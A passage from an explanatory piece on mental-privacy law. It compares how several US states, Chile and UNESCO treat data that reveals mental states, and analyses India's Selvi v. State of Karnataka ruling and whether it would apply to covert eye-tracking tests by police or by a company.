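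| California | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Montana | Yes | Probably | No | Probably not |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Probably | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UNESCO (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they reveal mental states | Yes, if it reveals mental states |

### When the state does the testing

Police might also want to use covert probing, for example by recording a suspect's eye movements while he looks at a tablet in a waiting room. Japanese police routinely use the open version, and courts accept the results. India's Supreme Court was much stricter in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), a case about three techniques that Indian investigators had used on suspects: questioning under sedative drugs, the polygraph, and a brain-wave test for knowledge of a crime.

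The court first decided that the right against self-incrimination applied. India's constitution protects a person accused of an offence from being compelled to be a witness against himself, but police may still take fingerprints by force, because fingerprints are physical evidence and reveal nothing that the person knows. The court held that the results of these tests are testimony, because investigators use them to learn what a person knows, even if the person never speaks. It rejected the argument that brain waves and sweat are only physical evidence. This reasoning protects against inferences about what a person knows, whichever sensor the police use, so it would seem to cover eye movements.

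The court also relied on the right to personal liberty, which it read as protecting mental privacy. This right covers witnesses as well as suspects, and it applies even if prosecutors never use the results in court. The court banned the use of any of the three techniques without consent. Someone who volunteers must have access to a lawyer and give consent before a magistrate. Even then, the results are not admissible, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. Courts may still admit evidence, such as a hidden weapon, that the police find with the help of a voluntary test.

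Whether *Selvi* applies to a covert test depends partly on what counts as compulsion. Nobody forces an unaware suspect to do anything, and in *R.M. Malkani v. State of Maharashtra* (1973) the same court allowed a secretly recorded telephone call as evidence because the speaker had talked freely. But that speaker chose what to say, while a suspect doesn't choose to reveal through eye movements that a face is familiar. Since the court excluded even the results of tests that people had agreed to, it would be strange to admit results from a test the suspect knew nothing about. The requirement of consent before a magistrate also rules out any secret test by the police.

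The judgment offers less protection against a company. The right against self-incrimination belongs to people accused of offences, and a player isn't accused of anything when a game identifies which faces they know. The reasoning about mental privacy fits the player's situation better, but the court developed it to limit investigators, so a player would have to persuade a court to extend it to a private business.
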